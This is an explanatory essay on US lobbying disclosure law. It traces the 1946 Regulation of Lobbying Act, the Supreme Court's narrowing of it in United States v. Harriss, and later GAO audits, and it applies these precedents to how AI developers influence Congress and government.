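# Lobbying disclosure and AI developers: the 1946 Regulation of Lobbying Act as a precedent

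## What lobbying disclosure is, and how AI companies try to influence government

Lobbying disclosure rules require people and organisations that are paid to influence government to identify themselves, usually in a public register, and to report periodically who pays them, how much, and what subjects they lobby on. The United States government, most American states, Canada and the European Union all keep such registers. The main American law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), which Congress passed in 1995 and amended in 2007. It replaced the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 (the 1946 Act), under which most lobbyists never registered.

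AI developers, the companies that train and sell advanced AI models, now spend heavily on lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of new filings by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, about half of which aim to reduce harms from the technology. The companies want different things, and some favour more oversight, which makes it more useful to know what each one is asking for.

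### What counts as lobbying

In everyday speech, lobbying means any organised attempt to influence a government decision. Statutory definitions are narrower and vary from law to law. *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) explains that lobbying under the LDA is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a "covered" official on behalf of a client. The communication must concern federal legislation, a federal regulation or policy, the running of a federal programme (including the award of contracts, grants and permits), or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation.

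"Covered" officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, the Executive Office of the President, the top ranks of the agencies, political appointees and senior military officers. Career civil servants, even senior ones, are generally not covered. So an AI company that persuades a career agency official to change a technical standard has probably not made a "lobbying contact". A contractor probably hasn't made one either when its staff hold technical discussions that an existing federal contract requires, but this exception does not cover arguing for a policy or a new contract. "Lobbying activities" are lobbying contacts plus the research, planning and preparation behind them.

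All this is direct lobbying, which means communicating with officials, in person or in writing, to influence a law or government decision. Grassroots lobbying means spending money to get the public to press officials, for example through advertising or organised letters. An AI company lobbies directly when it sends its policy director to a senator's office, and at the grassroots when it pays for advertisements that ask voters to ring the senator.

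The line between grassroots lobbying and ordinary public argument is hard to draw. A tax regulation for charities, the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, counts a message to the public as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it, and encourages the recipient to act. Printing a legislator's telephone number counts as encouragement, and so does naming a legislator as undecided. But an article that praises a pending bill and recommends its enactment, without asking anything of the reader, is generally not grassroots lobbying. (Certain paid mass-media advertisements about highly publicised bills face a stricter presumption.) The test is clear, but that clarity also lets a competent copywriter write messages that fall outside it. In the LDA, Congress left grassroots lobbying out of the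 definition of lobbying activities.

### Disclosure is not a limit

Disclosure rules allow conduct as long as people report it, while limits forbid or cap the conduct itself. Federal lobbying law has both. Its limits bar officials from accepting certain gifts from lobbyists and make some former congressional staff wait a year before lobbying their old colleagues. But nobody needs permission to lobby Congress, and no law caps what a company may spend on it.

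Federal law requires disclosure of lobbying rather than banning it, largely for constitutional reasons. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the Congressional Research Service describes registration as a way to monitor professional lobbyists without preventing anyone from petitioning. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), which upheld the 1946 Act. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress "has not sought to prohibit these pressures". It wanted to know who was being hired, who was paying and how much, because individual members could not investigate every pressure on them.

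Justice William Douglas, in dissent, was less comfortable with the distinction. People who cannot tell whether a registration law covers them may decide not to write an article or give a speech, and the disclosure rule then restrains speech. Douglas did not deny that Congress could unmask paid agents who pose as members of the public. He objected more to vague drafting than to disclosure, and people raise the same objection whenever someone proposes extending a register from direct to grassroots lobbying.

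An AI developer that accurately reports its lobbying spending may still spend as much as it likes against a safety bill. A disclosure law constrains the company, if at all, through the people who read the filings. POGO published its count on 21 October 2026, the day after third-quarter reports were due. Anyone preparing to vote on an AI bill could have used it, but nothing required them to.

### Who has to register

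Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a *lobbyist* is someone whom a client pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Suppose an AI company with no lobbyists tells an employee on 1 June to contact the member of Congress for its home district about a bill. She does so and spends a quarter of her working time on the issue, but nobody has to register yet because she has made only one contact. When she contacts the member again on 5 August, she becomes a lobbyist. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, gives a nearly identical example.

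Registration also depends on spending. An organisation with its own lobbyists may spend up to $16,000 a quarter on lobbying without registering. If the employee's lobbying costs the company $10,000 that quarter and the company pays an outside lobbying firm another $7,000, the total is $17,000, so the company has 45 days to register. It becomes a *registrant*, the firm or organisation that files the reports, and names its employee as a lobbyist. It is also its own *client*, the party on whose behalf the lobbying happens. The outside firm earns more than $3,500 a quarter from the company, so it registers separately if one of its staff meets the lobbyist test. It names the AI company as its client and lists its own lobbyists.

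A *registration threshold* is the amount of money, time or contact above which a person or organisation must register. The LDA combines all three. The dollar figures rise with inflation every four years, next in January 2029 according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. The 20% time threshold is fixed, and it probably matters more to a large company. If the chief executive had made the calls instead, and a dozen more to senators, while spending 5% of her time on the subject, she would not be a lobbyist. A company whose only advocates were executives like her would not have to register, however much it spent.

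Unregistered lobbying, which many writers call shadow lobbying, is unreported paid work to influence government. As the example shows, much of it may be legal.

### The routes open to an AI company

Contact by registered lobbyists is one way among several to affect policy. Different federal laws cover the others, or none does.

| Route | What it involves | Federal disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Employed lobbyists | Staff contact officials as a regular part of their job | LDA: the company registers and reports each quarter |
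| Hired firms | Outside lobbyists work for the company as client | LDA: the firm files separately for each client |
| Executives' own meetings | A chief executive talks to the President, members of Congress or agency heads | LDA names the executive only if she meets the lobbyist test |
| Trade associations and coalitions | Companies pay into a common body, which lobbies for them | LDA: the association files under its own name |
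| Advertising to the public | The company pays for messages that urge voters to press officials | Outside the LDA's definition of lobbying |
| Election spending | Money supports or attacks candidates, often through super PACs, committees with no ceiling on what they raise and spend | Campaign finance law, with its own reports |
| Funded research and advocacy groups | Grants go to think tanks, academics and nonprofits that argue for a policy | No general duty; many nonprofits need not name donors publicly |

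State and foreign registers draw these lines differently. Even within the federal system, contact that the LDA nominally covers may leave little trace. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, met AI executives at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) pictured Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg beside them at the briefing afterwards, and reported that Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. The public knows about that meeting because there were cameras. A quarterly report (form LD-2) lists the chambers and agencies that a registrant's lobbyists contacted, but not the officials they met. If a senator met privately with an executive who falls below the 20% threshold, the report would name neither of them.

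Trade associations obscure companies' lobbying in another way. Under the LDA, an association must name a member as an "affiliated organisation" only if that member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or directing it. Paying dues and attending the general meeting does not count. A member already named on the association's public website can often be left off the form too. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on money in politics, put the lobbying of 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026 in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). That is a fair measure of the whole effort, but nobody can tell from an association's total what position any one member wanted it to take.

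The largest sums seem to fall outside lobbying law. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors. The Center is an advocacy group that wants stricter campaign finance law. The three companies in POGO's count had spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. The two figures cover different payers (the first includes investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the second includes Nvidia), so they don't show how any single company divided its spending. Still, a person who read only the lobbying reports would miss most of the money.

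### Three questions for any disclosure law

A law can base the duty to disclose on payment, time spent, the number of contacts, the kind of official contacted or the method of persuasion, and each choice leaves somebody out. The LDA's time test excludes a chief executive who spends 5% of her time on lobbying, and one of its definitions excludes advertising.

Two disclosure laws that require filing under the same conditions can differ greatly in how much they reveal, depending on what the filer must report. A breakdown of spending by bill is more informative than a quarterly total, and a list of meetings is more informative than a list of agencies.

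Under the LDA, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House receive and review the filings, but only the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia can enforce the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, also examines compliance every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) found that most registered lobbyists could support what they had filed, though 22% of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed relevant earlier federal jobs. It also counted 12,391 cases of failure to file that Congress referred to the Justice Department between 2016 and 2025. Because these checks start from people already on the register, a sample of reports does not include anyone who should have registered and never did.

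### Why the 1946 Act is the precedent

Before 1946, Congress had tried lobbying disclosure only in limited forms. The House made lobbyists register with its Clerk in 1876, but the rule lapsed with that Congress. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covered only people who worked for foreign principals. The 1946 Act was the first lasting federal law on lobbying in general. It required disclosure but did not restrict the conduct itself, and most proposals for AI companies would do the same.

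They also knew there was more than one way to influence Congress. The committee reports on the bill, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in 1954, began with people who never visited the Capitol but prompted letters and telegrams from all over the country. The committees expected the law to make those people disclose where their money came from. AI companies' advertising now poses roughly the same problem, with online video in place of telegrams.

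The 1946 Act is an imperfect precedent because it covered only legislation in Congress, whereas AI developers also lobby the White House and the agencies, on contracts and export rules as well as bills. But it was in force for almost fifty years, long enough to show what happens when a law with a broad aim is read narrowly and nobody is responsible for finding people who do not file.

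## The 1946 Act and how the Supreme Court narrowed it

The ideas in the 1946 Act date from the 1930s, when senators discovered that a utility company had been faking messages from the public. In 1935, as Congress considered a bill to break up the large holding companies that owned electricity and gas suppliers, protest telegrams poured into members' offices. Hugo Black, the Alabama senator who chaired a special committee on the utility lobby, suspected that the companies had organised the protest, according to the U.S. Senate's history of the inquiry. He was right about at least one town, Warren, Pennsylvania, where the manager of a telegraph company testified that a holding company's representative had written the messages himself, put names from the city directory on 1,300 of them and paid to send them, according to the United Press Association's July 1935 dispatch *Utility Companies*.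 Time magazine identified the company as Associated Gas & Electric and reported that its representative had admitted sending hundreds of telegrams without authorisation.

Congress at first regulated lobbying one industry at a time. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required people who lobbied for utility holding companies to file reports. A 1936 law placed much the same requirement on shipping lobbyists, and the Foreign Agents Registration Act followed in 1938. The political scientist Belle Zeller judged in *The Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act* (1948) that the three laws covered only a few of the groups with a continuous influence in Washington.

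All general lobbying bills before 1946 failed, but they influenced the Act. Black's own bill defined lobbying as "any effort to influence the action of Congress", whether by handing out literature or by interviewing members. Representative Smith's House bill of 1936 at first covered organisations that collected money "in whole or in part" to influence legislation. Smith then proposed replacing those words with "principally", because he did not want large national organisations, some with millions of members, to report everybody's dues when they took only an occasional interest in a bill and spent a small part of the money on lobbying. The 1946 Act also used the word "principally", which caused a good deal of trouble.

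Congress finally passed a general lobbying law as a small part of a bill about Congress itself. In *Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946* (1946), the Joint Committee on the Organization of Congress proposed to merge the 48 standing committees of the House into far fewer, give them professional staff, raise members' salaries and stop Congress spending its time on private claims and bridges. The lobbying title comes between the sections on schooling for congressional pages and the Federal Tort Claims Act. The committee complained that legislators were "beset by swarms of lobbyists" and could not easily tell what the majority wanted. It thought members would judge pressure groups better if they knew who belonged to them and who funded them, and it called publicity "a mild step forward". The bill became law on 2 August 1946.

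### What lobbyists had to swear to

The U.S. Congress' *Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act* (1946) imposed two main filing duties. In practice, section 305 applied mostly to organisations and section 308 to the individuals who lobbied for them.

| | Section 305 | Section 308 |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Every person "receiving any contributions or expending any money" to influence legislation | Anyone who takes pay to try to influence legislation |
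| With whom | The Clerk of the House | The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate |
| When | In the first ten days of each quarter | Before starting work, then in the first ten days of each quarter |
| What | Contributors of $500 or more; recipients of $10 or more, with the amount, date and purpose; totals for the year | Employer, pay and expenses; then money received and spent, the recipients, the legislation at stake, and any periodicals in which the lobbyist placed articles |

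A "person" could be an individual, a company, an association or a committee, and every filing had to be under oath. The $10 threshold applied to the year's total for each recipient, so an organisation had to name almost everybody it paid in connection with lobbying. The Clerk had to keep section 305 statements open to public inspection for only two years, although the section 308 filings also went into the Congressional Record.

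Section 308 did not require registration from people who merely appeared before a congressional committee or from public officials acting in their official capacity. It also exempted newspapers and periodicals that published news, editorials and paid advertisements about a bill in the ordinary course of business, provided that they did nothing else to promote or defeat it. The title as a whole did not apply to party committees or to anything already regulated under the Federal Corrupt Practices Act, the campaign finance law of the day.

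Every violation was a crime, and a first conviction was a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. Section 310(b) also barred the convicted person for three years from trying to influence legislation, directly or indirectly, or appearing before a congressional committee to support or oppose it. Breaking that ban was a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A lobbyist who failed to file a quarterly report therefore risked losing part of the constitutional right to petition Congress, and this penalty nearly led the courts to strike down the whole Act.

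### The lobbyists Congress had in mind

The Joint Committee began its explanation of the title by saying that it would not curtail free speech, the press or the right of petition. It would also not apply to people who came to Congress voluntarily and without pay, or to organisations "formed for other purposes" whose efforts to influence legislation were "merely incidental". Smith had used the same words to describe the 1936 bill to the House.

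The committee then described three kinds of lobbyist whom it did expect to cover. The first organised letters and telegrams from a distance, many of which, it said, were based on misinformation. The second came to Washington because their employers wrongly believed that they had some mysterious influence over members of Congress. The third were "entirely honest and respectable" representatives of business, professional and philanthropic organisations, who gave their views openly. Like the second group, they would have to register and state who employed them and what they earned.

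The committee wanted the people behind the letters and telegrams to disclose "the sources of their collections". It seems to have assumed that such campaigns always ran on money raised from others, an assumption that mattered later. In Warren, Pennsylvania, however, nobody had collected money for the telegrams. The holding company's representative paid for them, presumably with the company's own money.

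### A mismatch between two sections

The statute reflected the same assumption. Section 305 applied to a person who either received contributions or spent money to influence legislation. Section 307, headed "Persons to whom applicable", limited the title to a person who "solicits, collects, or receives" money, with no mention of spending. Section 305 therefore covered a company that used its own funds to influence Congress, but section 307 did not. The Joint Committee repeated both formulas a few paragraphs apart in its explanation without noting the difference.

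Section 307 also covered only money "to be used principally to aid" the passage or defeat of legislation, or a person whose "principal purpose" was to do so. The committee had been inconsistent on this too. In one place it described the title as a rule for groups whose "principal activity" was influencing legislation, and in another it excluded only groups whose lobbying was incidental. Many organisations fell between the two descriptions. Before the bill passed, Senator Hawkes asked Senator La Follette, who chaired the Joint Committee, to assure him that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and similar bodies would be exempt. La Follette refused, saying it would depend on what they did.

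Senator McClellan worried that the same uncertainty could make the law reach too far. Zeller records that he wanted it to cover only professional lobbyists. The president of a farm or labour federation, he said, should not have to register before discussing a bill with his own state's delegation, and a law that required this was "probably an abridgment of the civil rights of our citizens". Once the Act was in force, the Justice Department read it broadly. Its special assistant on lobbying, Irving Kaufman, told a Senate committee in February 1948 that "principal purpose" meant any purpose that was not incidental, and that any other interpretation would defeat Congress's intent.

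### The challenges in court

In January 1948 the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a business lobby that had figured in a congressional investigation as early as 1913, sued to stop the Attorney General from prosecuting it under the Act. A three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for NAM in March 1952, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. McGrath*. Judge Holtzoff, writing for the panel, could not tell what it meant to influence legislation "indirectly". It might mean getting other people to contact members of Congress, publishing advertisements, or persuading people who would then help to form public opinion. He also found "principal purpose" unclear, because it could mean one of several main purposes or only the chief one. A criminal law has to tell people what the crime is, so the panel held sections 303 to 307 void for vagueness.

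The panel also objected to the three-year ban, which it thought plainly violated the First Amendment. Holtzoff compared it to a law that took away a convicted person's right to a lawyer for three years. In October 1952 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment as moot in *McGrath v. National Association of Manufacturers of the U.S.* and left the constitutional question open.

The criminal case that settled it concerned farm prices. Prosecutors charged the National Farm Committee, a Texas corporation, along with Harriss, Ralph W. Moore and Linder, Georgia's commissioner of agriculture. The defendants allegedly wanted to pass laws that would raise the prices of agricultural commodities and commodity futures, and to defeat laws that would lower them. The National Farm Committee had allegedly failed to report money it collected. Moore and Harriss had allegedly failed to report money they spent,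 partly on people who spoke to members of Congress at public functions and hearings, but largely on a campaign to get interested groups and individuals to write letters. Prosecutors also charged Moore and Linder with lobbying for pay without registering, but did not accuse any of the defendants of bribery or deceit.

Holtzoff, now sitting alone, heard this case too and dismissed it in January 1953. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision is titled *United States v. Harris* (1953), with one "s" missing from the defendant's name. The earlier case had not involved section 308, which required paid individuals to register, so the government could hope to save at least that section. Holtzoff ruled that section 308 fell along with section 305 because a single penalty clause enforced both, its three-year ban was unconstitutional, and he could not divide the clause.

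The government appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which was then dealing with a different dispute about the meaning of "lobbying". A House committee had asked Edward Rumely who was buying political books in bulk from his organisation, the Committee for Constitutional Government. Rumely refused to answer and was convicted of contempt, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Rumely* recounts. In 1953 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an appeals court decision overturning the conviction. The House had authorised an inquiry into "lobbying activities", which the justices took to mean representations made directly to Congress, its members or its committees. This excluded attempts "to saturate the thinking of the community", which the committee's chairman had wanted to investigate. The Court said that investigating every effort to sway public opinion through books and periodicals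 would raise First Amendment doubts. *Rumely* concerned a House resolution rather than the 1946 Act, but a year later the Court applied the same definition to the Act.

### How the Court saved the Act

The Court decided *United States v. Harriss* on 7 June 1954. Chief Justice Warren wrote for five justices, three dissented, and Justice Clark took no part. Warren started from the rule that doubtful cases at the edges do not void a criminal statute that plainly covers some general class of conduct. If a reasonable reading can make the statute definite enough, he wrote, a court has a duty to adopt that reading. He spent the rest of the opinion looking for such a reading of the 1946 Act.

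Warren resolved the mismatch between sections 305 and 307 by holding that only people covered by section 307 had to report under section 305 or register under section 308. The government had argued that a person who only spent money must still report the spending. Warren rejected this as contrary to section 307's heading, language and history. The committee reports said that section 307 defined the application of the lobbying title, and Representative Dirksen had told the House that it contained the gist of the lobbying provisions. Warren said Congress would have to pass new legislation to adopt the government's version.

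Warren next narrowed the phrase "to influence, directly or indirectly" by borrowing from *Rumely*. He read it to mean lobbying in the commonly accepted sense, which was direct communication with members of Congress on pending or proposed federal legislation. He thought that even if the Constitution did not allow a law that covered propaganda aimed at the general public, Congress would have wanted the narrower law to survive. Congress had included a clause in the 1946 statute under which the rest would stand if a court struck down any one application.

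On "principal purpose" he moved in the other direction. La Follette's reply to Hawkes persuaded him that Congress had chosen the word only to leave out incidental lobbying. Organisations could not escape merely because lobbying was one of several main activities, or the Act would become "a mere exhortation". The result was a test with three conditions, all of which a person had to meet:

1. The person solicited, collected or received contributions.
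2. Influencing the passage or defeat of legislation in Congress was one of the main purposes of the person, or of the contributions.
3. The person meant to do this through direct communication with members of Congress.

Warren relaxed the condition about purpose to keep the Act effective, but he accepted a large gap in the condition about money because he found it in the words Congress had used.

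After narrowing the Act, Warren dealt with the First Amendment fairly briefly. He thought that special interests could drown out the public while "masquerading as proponents of the public weal", and that Congress could protect itself against them. Congress had used a similar power to protect elections in the Corrupt Practices Act. The defendants replied that people outside the Act might still stay silent for fear of prosecution. Warren thought that the narrow reading removed any reasonable fear. He compared any fear that remained to the caution that libel laws induce, and considered the danger too remote to justify striking down the statute.

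The Court held only that Congress could require disclosure "at least within the bounds of the Act as we have construed it", and it did not decide whether a wider law would be valid. It also did not decide whether the three-year ban was constitutional, because no court had yet imposed it on the defendants and, if it later proved unconstitutional, a judge could remove it and keep the fine and the prison term. The Court thus rejected Holtzoff's reasoning without answering his objection to the ban. It restored the charges and sent the case back to the district court, but the government had lost much of its argument. Six of the seven charges under section 305 were about spending, and on Warren's reading they could succeed only if the spenders had also collected or received money.

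### The dissents

Justice Douglas was inclined to agree with the majority after oral argument but changed his mind on further study. He tested the Act with five examples: a speaker who urges a trade union to work for the repeal of a labour law, a manufacturers' association that advertises in newspapers for a sales tax, a farm group that raises money for a public education programme on world trade, oil companies that put agents in Washington to persuade members of Congress, and a religious or business group that raises money to ask people to write to their representatives. Douglas argued that all of them hope to influence legislation and that the Act's wording fits each equally well. The majority read the Act to exclude the speech, the advertisements and the education programme and to cover whatever involved contact with Congress, but the phrase "direct communication with Congress" appears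 nowhere in the Act.

He also objected, on the defendants' behalf, that no reading the Court gave the statute in 1954 could have warned people who had acted years earlier.

Justice Black joined this dissent. Nineteen years earlier, as a senator, he had exposed the Warren telegrams and proposed a definition of lobbying at least as broad as the one he voted to strike down.

Justice Jackson wrote a blunter separate opinion. He called the Act "so mischievously vague" that the government responsible for enforcing it had misunderstood it, and said the Court had replaced it with something "not much like any Act passed by Congress". He said Congress had covered people who raised money for lobbying, people who raised and spent it, and people who only spent it. The Court had dropped the last group, although Jackson supposed that the worse evils lay in how lobbyists spent money. It had also deleted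 "indirectly" and then, "as if to compensate", stretched "principal purpose" to cover a substantial part. He warned that a later Court could read the Act broadly again, so people relied on the decision at their peril. Jackson agreed that Congress could make paid lobbyists disclose their principals and their receipts, but he wanted the Court to point out the Act's defects and leave the rewriting to Congress.

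The dissents' reading of the 1946 text is hard to dispute. A detail in section 308 supports it, though none of the justices discussed it. A registered lobbyist had to list the periodicals in which he had "caused to be published any articles or editorials". That would be an odd requirement in a law concerned only with conversations at the Capitol. Zeller reached a similar view in *Regulation of Pressure Groups and Lobbyists* (1958), where she wrote that Congress had meant to regulate indirect as well as direct communication but had done so in vague and ambiguous language. The majority's best defence is practical. Striking down the Act would have left the country with no general lobbying law until Congress wrote another, which it did not do until 1995.

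### Two common mistakes about *Harriss*

People often say that the Court limited the Act to those who spent more than half their time lobbying. The House Judiciary Committee's *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* (1995), the report on the bill that replaced the 1946 Act, lists the exclusion of individuals who spent less than half their time lobbying among the gaps that *Harriss* had created.

Under Warren's opinion, influencing legislation only had to be one of a person's main purposes, and activity directed "in substantial part" at influencing legislation by direct communication also met the test. This was close to what Kaufman had argued for the government in 1948. The opinion does not mention half of anyone's time. Jackson complained that the Court had expanded the phrase "principal purpose," which would make little sense if it had just exempted everyone below 50%.

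The opinion is partly responsible for the misunderstanding. A "main purpose" and a "substantial part" are different standards, since an organisation can devote a substantial part of its work to something that is not among its main purposes. Warren put no number on either. He cited tax law, under which a charity could lose its exemption if a "substantial part" of its activities went on influencing legislation, but that phrase was also imprecise. A lawyer with a reluctant client could read "principal" in the statute, find no figure in the opinion, and advise that a part-time lobbyist need not register. The committee probably described the way people had come to apply the Act as the Court's ruling.

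*Harriss* also seems to have left some grassroots lobbying within the Act, although it is often said to have removed all of it. The three conditions suggest complete removal, and Jackson believed that the Court had struck out "indirectly" entirely. But when Warren explained what Congress had wanted disclosed "at the very least", he listed direct pressures exerted by lobbyists themselves, through their hirelings, or "through an artificially stimulated letter campaign". He attached a footnote with the committee's description of the people who organised letters and telegrams.

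These passages are consistent if "direct communication" refers to where the message ends up, since a letter that a lobbyist has persuaded a voter to write still goes straight to a member of Congress. The Act would then cover an organised letter campaign but not an attempt to change public opinion in general, and the organisations that Warren thought might be beyond Congress's power would be those "seeking to propagandize the general public". Douglas understood the majority in much the same way, as applying the Act to those paid to "buttonhole" members and those who collected and spent money to get others to do so.

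This is the better reading of the opinion, but it isn't certain. The Court was judging the statute on its face and did not have to decide whether it covered any particular letter campaign. The opinion's formal summary mentions only direct communication, and people who wanted to avoid registering had an incentive to quote the summary rather than the sentence about letters.

The opinion also leaves the position of congressional staff less settled than later accounts suggest. The House Judiciary Committee wrote in 1995 that the Act covered the lobbying of members but not of their staffs. That follows naturally from the words "direct communication with members of Congress", but Warren never discussed staff. He sometimes wrote simply of communication "with Congress", and the *Rumely* formula included its committees. The original text had no such limit, because section 307 depended on the purpose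 of the money and did not specify whom the lobbyist had to contact. The restriction also came at an awkward time, because the reorganisation bill that contained the lobbying title allowed each standing committee up to four permanent professional staff, whom lobbyists would soon want to meet.

### An AI developer under the Court's test

An AI developer might sell access to its models, employ a policy team in Washington, pay for online advertisements against a safety bill and belong to a trade association. If the 1946 Act were still in force as the Court read it, it would cover only the developer's dealings with Congress.

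The company itself would almost certainly have nothing to report, whether it spent $50,000 on lobbying or $50 million. It pays for lobbying out of revenue, and customers who buy a chatbot subscription are not contributing to a campaign. Investors' money would not meet the condition about purpose, even if a prosecutor argued that it was a "contribution" because the statute defines the term to include a loan or an advance of anything of value. Investors mostly pay for computing and staff in the hope of a return, and influencing Congress is not one of the main purposes of the company or of their money. POGO's quarterly counts of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend rely on reports that the companies file under the present law, and section 305 would not have required those reports.

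Section 308 applies to individuals, so employees have to be considered separately. The Court did not say whether a salary satisfies the condition about money, but if it did not, the registration charges against Moore and Linder, who had allegedly taken pay to lobby, would be hard to sustain. A policy director who spends a third of her time meeting senators about AI bills would therefore probably have to register. She is paid, influencing legislation is one of the main purposes of her job, and she talks to members directly. She would have to state under oath her salary, her expenses and the legislation she was hired to support or oppose. The form would name her employer but would not disclose its total spending on lobbying.

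The company could lawfully keep even this much off the public register by dividing the work. The policy team could deal only with congressional aides, which on the usual reading of *Harriss* is not communication with members. The chief executive could hold all the meetings with senators and representatives. She is paid to run the company, so her lobbying would be incidental and she would not have to register either.

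The debate over letter campaigns hardly matters for the advertisements as long as the developer pays for them. Even if they asked readers to write to a senator and a court treated the resulting letters as direct communication, the developer would owe no report, because it would not have solicited or received contributions. Associated Gas & Electric would have been in the same position with its telegrams, although its representative in Warren might have had to register as an individual if lobbying was a large part of his job.

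The position changes when a developer's money passes through another organisation. A trade association that collects dues meets all three conditions if lobbying members of Congress is one of its main purposes. It would have to name each contributor of $500 or more towards that work, including the developer, whether or not the developer helped to plan the lobbying. The LDA is looser, since an association can leave out a member that takes no active part. But under the 1946 Act the Court required reports only of contributions meant for direct communication with Congress, so an association that also publishes research and runs conferences could argue that most of its dues were for those activities.

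An advocacy group that the developer funds to run the same advertisements would easily meet the conditions about money and purpose. Whether it had to report would then depend on how the sentence about the letter campaign is read. If an organised appeal to write to Congress counts, the group must disclose the developer's contribution and what it spent on the campaign. If only personal contact counts, it need not disclose either. If the advertisement told viewers that the bill would eliminate jobs, without asking them to contact anybody, the group would have nothing to report on either reading.

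## How the 1946 Act worked in practice

Congress kept the 1946 Act for 41 years after *Harriss*, although its own auditors repeatedly told it that the Act did not work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, testified or reported on the Act eight times between 1971 and 1983, and once more in 1991. Its most detailed numbers come from two audits, of filings for 1974 and 1989, which measured problems in registered lobbyists' filings. The audits are much weaker evidence about people who never registered, many of whom were probably obeying the law.

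### What the auditors found on file

GAO's *Federal regulation of lobbying act, difficulties in enforcement and administration* (1975) examined one quarter's filings from 1974. Keller, GAO's deputy head, summarized the results for a House subcommittee in *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (1979). Of the nearly 2,000 lobbyists who filed, more than 60% were late. Nearly half of the filings were "defective on their face", meaning that a clerk could have seen the fault from the form alone. A false report with every box filled in would have counted as sound, so the true share of bad reports was probably higher.

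The second audit was much larger. About 6,000 individuals and organisations filed for 1989, and they produced 32,009 quarterly reports because lobbyists had to report separately for each client. Socolar (1991), in *Federal Lobbying*, told a Senate subcommittee that 62% of those reports arrived late. But the Act allowed only ten days after the end of a quarter, which GAO doubted was enough for such a detailed form, and about two-thirds of the late reports came in within the next ten days. Another 2,687 reports, or 8% of the total, were more than a month late. The only consequence for the people who sent them was that the Congressional Record listed their reports a quarter later.

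Even when lobbyists filed their reports on time, readers usually got the information too late to act on it. Abrams and Sachs, in *Making Lobbyists Accountable* (1986), estimated that it could be six months old by the time the clerks had prepared it for distribution. A group fighting a tax bill might not learn that its opponents had outspent it until long after the Senate had voted.

GAO checked a random sample of 209 initial registrations and 1,107 quarterly reports for completeness against the law and the form's instructions. About 85% of the registrations and 94% of the quarterly reports were incomplete. Of the quarterly reports, 43% lacked only one or two items, while 74 lacked six or more. Among the reports from organisations, 37% lacked the section on contributors of $500 or more, which was information Congress had wanted. These blanks do not prove that anyone was hiding a contributor,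 since an organisation with no contributors of that size may have skipped the question.

The form was partly to blame for incomplete reports. Socolar called the form and its instructions "models of confusion". It used "employer" in one place for the organisation that did the lobbying and in another, apparently, for the client who paid for it. Of 541 reports from organisations, 433 did not list the employees or agents who lobbied for them. This was the most common serious omission, and GAO suspected that the confusion over "employer" helped explain it.

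### Who was missing from the register

GAO had no list of everybody who ought to have registered, so it used a commercial directory. *Washington Representatives 1990* contained 13,501 entries for people and organisations in government affairs, public relations, law and similar work. The auditors matched the directory by computer against the 1989 register and found about 9,800 names that were not on it. (They tested for names that the computer had missed because of different spellings, and found that these made up less than 2% of the unmatched entries.)

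GAO warned that many people in the directory did not lobby Congress, and some had no contact with the federal government at all, so the 9,800 who were unregistered were not necessarily all lobbyists. To find out what the unregistered people did, the auditors picked 50 at random and interviewed 16 of them. Of the rest, 22 were unavailable, eight had left the firm, three refused and one was in fact registered. Twelve of the 16 said that they dealt with federal legislation, contacted members of Congress or their staff, and tried to influence what the legislature or the executive did. One described himself as a professional lobbyist who spent a quarter of his time on direct advocacy with congressional contacts.

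Twelve out of 16 is 75%, but with so few answers, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about half to more than 90%. The 34 people GAO did not interview add even more uncertainty. If none of them did this kind of work, the share falls to 12 in 50, or about a quarter. The interviews therefore show that a good deal of lobbying-type work went on outside the register, but the 75% figure can't be reliably applied to all 9,800.

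The GAO interviews also don't show that anybody broke the law, because GAO asked whether people had contacted "either" a member of Congress or congressional staff. On the usual reading of *Harriss*, only contact with members counted, so a person who dealt solely with staff could answer yes and still have no duty to register. When the House Judiciary Committee cited the interviews in 1995, it wrote that three-quarters of the people had contacted "both Members of Congress and their staffs", which made the finding look like much stronger evidence of a breach than it was. The committee also said that many unregistered lobbyists were probably not required to register.

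Other answers in the same survey suggest how much the Act left out by design. Fourteen of the 16 dealt with executive branch officials, 13 dealt with Congress, and six took part in grassroots efforts to influence federal policy. A person could do executive branch and grassroots work full-time without having to file a report under the Act.

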